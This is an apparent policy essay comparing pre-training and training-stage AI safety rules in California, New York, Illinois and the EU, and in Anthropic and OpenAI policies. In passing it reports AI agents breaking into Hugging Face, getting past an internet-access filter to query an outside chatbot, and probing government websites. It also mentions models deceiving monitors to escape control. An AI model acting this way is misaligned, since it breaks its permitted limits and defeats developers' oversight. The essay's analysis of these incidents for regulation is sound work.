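The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) was the clearest proposal for duties that begin before training. Both houses passed it that August. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and it addressed only "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and harm on a similar scale from a model acting with little human supervision. The bill did not cover stereotypes, energy use or leaked personal details, which took up much of the argument about GPT-3 and its successors.

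Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers;
- be able to shut down the training run promptly, along with every copy of the model under its control;
- write a safety protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, publish a redacted version and send that version to the state's Attorney General.

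The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and under what conditions it would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether staff had followed it.

This was a plan for testing a model, and a developer could have written it without forecasting the model's capabilities. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm only later, before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. To write the plan, though, developers would still have had to decide in advance what would make them stop. There is no record that OpenAI did this for GPT-3 or that DeepMind did it for Gopher.

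A developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm after testing. This would have mattered most for open releases. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care that altered copies did not cause critical harm, although it could have shut down only the copies it controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties for the resulting model.

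An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior executive would have had to sign a statement about it. The Attorney General could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty was up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat. For the cheapest run the bill covered, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million, and they would have risen with the cost of training.

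SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check on any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. The operator would have had to find out who the customer was and whether it intended to train such a model, and to be able to switch off the customer's machines. It would not have had to judge whether the model was safe. In 2019, by contrast, Google's cloud programme gave Connor Leahy his first chips without asking what they were for.

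### The veto

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

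His first point is sound. A model's abilities do not depend on size alone, so a compute limit will miss some dangerous models. That is a reason to add other criteria, but not necessarily to drop the limit.

The second point is weaker against duties that begin before training, because nobody has used the model yet. At that stage a regulator can examine little besides the planned compute, the cost, the training text and the developer's intentions. If the state followed the objection consistently, it would regulate only how models are used, and would have no authority over a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

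Newsom vetoed the bill but agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that the state might have to act without Congress. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a press release that the industry's voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He added that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology without any binding restrictions from American policymakers.

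### SB 53 and the decision it leaves out

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The act, which took effect in January 2026, kept the earlier bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped its cost threshold. Compute used for fine-tuning and other later training also counts toward the threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

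A company becomes a "frontier developer" under the act as soon as it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute, but this status brings very few obligations at that point. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, which include how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, but do not include the decision to train one.

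The act also lets a large developer wait until the day of release to publish a summary of its risk assessments, which is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment.

California's rule on internal use goes further than any rule developers faced between 2018 and 2021. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. A company that kept a large enough model secret, as DeepMind once kept Gopher, would now have to tell the state about any such assessment, though the public would not see the summary.

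Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry such a company more.

A developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. If a company wrote that it would assess every model before training, California could fine it for skipping an assessment. The risk of a fine gives cautious companies a reason to promise as little as possible. But a company may rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

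Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly. If a model escaped its developer's control without injuring anyone or causing catastrophic damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had used deception to get around controls or monitoring. The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers would therefore not have to tell the state about many of the early warnings that could inform the next training run.

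### New York's register and Illinois' auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It is closer to California's SB 53 than the original was, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the entire original text, and much of the new text matches SB 53 almost word for word. New York's law is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and about repeat violations, which carry a maximum penalty of $3 million.

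One provision does apply before training. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This is close in form to a licence to train, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and nothing about the planned model or what it might do. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees the developer owes. A company that trains its models in another state needs to file only before it deploys or operates them in New York.

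The register could become more useful because the act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can require further reports if these would help safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. The office could use the register to identify which companies to ask about planned training runs.

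Illinois's governor signed the third law, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) dates the signing to July 6, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates it to July 7. Large developers must register from January 2027, giving the same kind of information that New York requires. From January 2028 they must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. No other American law requires such an audit.

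The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before the final text, sets fairly strict rules on auditors. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. OpenAI's outside partners on GPT-2 had no guarantee of publication. Under the Illinois act, the company can still make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

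The auditor determines whether the company has substantially complied with the act. A company that follows a weak framework would pass, and since the framework need not cover the decision to train, the audit need not cover it either. Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects that financial auditors will often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the necessary independence.

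All these state laws face opposition from the federal government. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the agencies think obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the New York and California laws could conflict with it. In June 2026 Trump signed another order, which set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Illinois would let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, but that rule must include independent audits, so a voluntary review is unlikely to qualify.

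### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing well in advance, so they will often know before training begins that a model will cross it. The notification does not have to include an assessment of what the model might do.

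Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to confirm a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. During development, they run lighter tests at points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute. They may continue developing the model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Before putting the model on the market, they send a full report to the Commission's AI Office.

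This goes further than the American laws because it makes continued training depend on an assessment. The weakness is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to judge whether it has met them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million, far more than California could impose for a single violation. By early October, after only two months of enforcement, it was too soon to tell how willing the Commission would be to question a training run.

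The act's duties also apply only if a model reaches the European market. A laboratory that trained a large model purely for its own research, as DeepMind did with Gopher, would probably not be subject to them.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced rules about training before any of these laws applied to them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic would pause if a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. In its Preparedness Framework, published that December, OpenAI said it would run tests at every doubling of effective compute and develop a model further only if its risk, after safeguards,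 was "high" or lower.

Under these rules, the timing of each test depends on how much a developer has scaled up since its last one. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, Anthropic's rule would have called for at least three tests and OpenAI's for about six, early enough for the developer to stop scaling up.

OpenAI revised its framework in 2025 and kept two thresholds. Models with "high" capability need adequate safeguards before release, and models with "critical" capability, which could create entirely new routes to severe harm, also need them during development. So the framework mainly governs release for models below the critical level.

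In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with a version built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

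The reasoning resembles Dario Amodei's lead-time argument for GPT-3. Under this condition, the promise lapses when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to skip a check. The change also illustrates Wiener's complaint about voluntary commitments, since no law required Anthropic to make the pledge or stopped the company from withdrawing it.

### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. The pause, in 2026, lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. Models learn much of their skill as agents at this stage, which follows the first round of training on text. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement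 learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then suspended other work, including training, in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

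For several weeks, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It disclosed this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI stopped twice in two months with a great deal of revenue at stake, which is evidence that developers will sometimes stop a run after committing money to it. But the September pause came only after an agent had evaded OpenAI's controls, and an assessment before training is supposed to find that kind of weakness first. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

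In September, OpenAI proposed that a safety case should precede continued frontier reinforcement-learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Requiring one would make the developer responsible for justifying the decision to continue, rather than leaving others to find a reason to stop. The proposal concerns a late stage of training, so it would not apply to a run like GPT-3's, which consisted only of learning to predict text. A safety case that a company writes for its own managers can also fail in the same way as the lead-time argument for GPT-3 did, because the people who want the run also judge whether it should happen.

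Outside evaluators could make that harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for evaluators from other organisations to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can see problems while there is still time to change a training run, which an annual auditor usually can't. But they can stop a run only if the company gives them that power, and these promises are voluntary, like the one Anthropic withdrew.

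### Whether any of this would cover GPT-3

A new model trained with GPT-3's compute, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would fall below every threshold for assessing catastrophic or systemic risk in these laws. The American threshold is more than 300 times that amount, and the European threshold for presuming systemic risk is about 30 times. A model like Megatron-Turing NLG would also fall below these thresholds. SB 1047 would have exempted GPT-3 on cost too, since its $7 million training cost was far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

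The EU would still impose some duties. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Its developer must then document the model, publish a summary of the training text and have a copyright policy. Bender and colleagues would have welcomed all three requirements in 2021. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, and the developer would then have to assess that risk.

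Exempting a model of that size makes sense now, when far more capable ones are in everyday use. But in 2020, GPT-3 was the largest dense model anyone had described, and nobody knew what it would be able to do. The risk came from how far OpenAI was going beyond anything it had tested, and a threshold set at a fixed number of operations is a poor measure of that. The companies' 2023 policies would have suited that situation better than any of the laws.

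The table sets out the position in early October 2026. The last column concerns a new model trained with GPT-3's compute.

| Rule | Before training | During training | Before internal use or release | Who checks, and the penalty | GPT-3's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Security, ability to shut down, written safety protocol | Follow the protocol | Assess critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Outside auditor and Attorney General; up to 10% of compute cost, 30% for a repeat | Not covered |
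| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notification, if the developer knows it will cross the limit | Tests at set points, under the code | Full risk report before going on the market | AI Office; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Documentation and copyright duties only |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No assessment | Security for unreleased weights | Framework covers release and extensive internal use; summary published by release | Attorney General; up to $1 million | Not covered |
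| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Company details, if it develops the model in the state | As in California | As in California | Attorney General and a new state office; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027 and 2028) | Company details, if it develops the model in the state | As in California, from 2028 | As in California, with the framework from 2028 | Yearly outside auditor and Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not covered |
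| Anthropic's policy (2026 version) | No unconditional promise to hold back | Pause depends on having a significant lead | Published risk reports | Mainly the company; no fixed penalty | No fixed size limit |
| OpenAI's framework (2025 version) | No general assessment | Safeguards at "critical" capability | Safeguards at "high" capability | Mainly the company; no fixed penalty | Depends on abilities |
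| OpenAI's safety-case proposal (2026) | Nothing for the first round of training | Safety case before continued frontier reinforcement learning | Not its subject | Not settled | Not covered |
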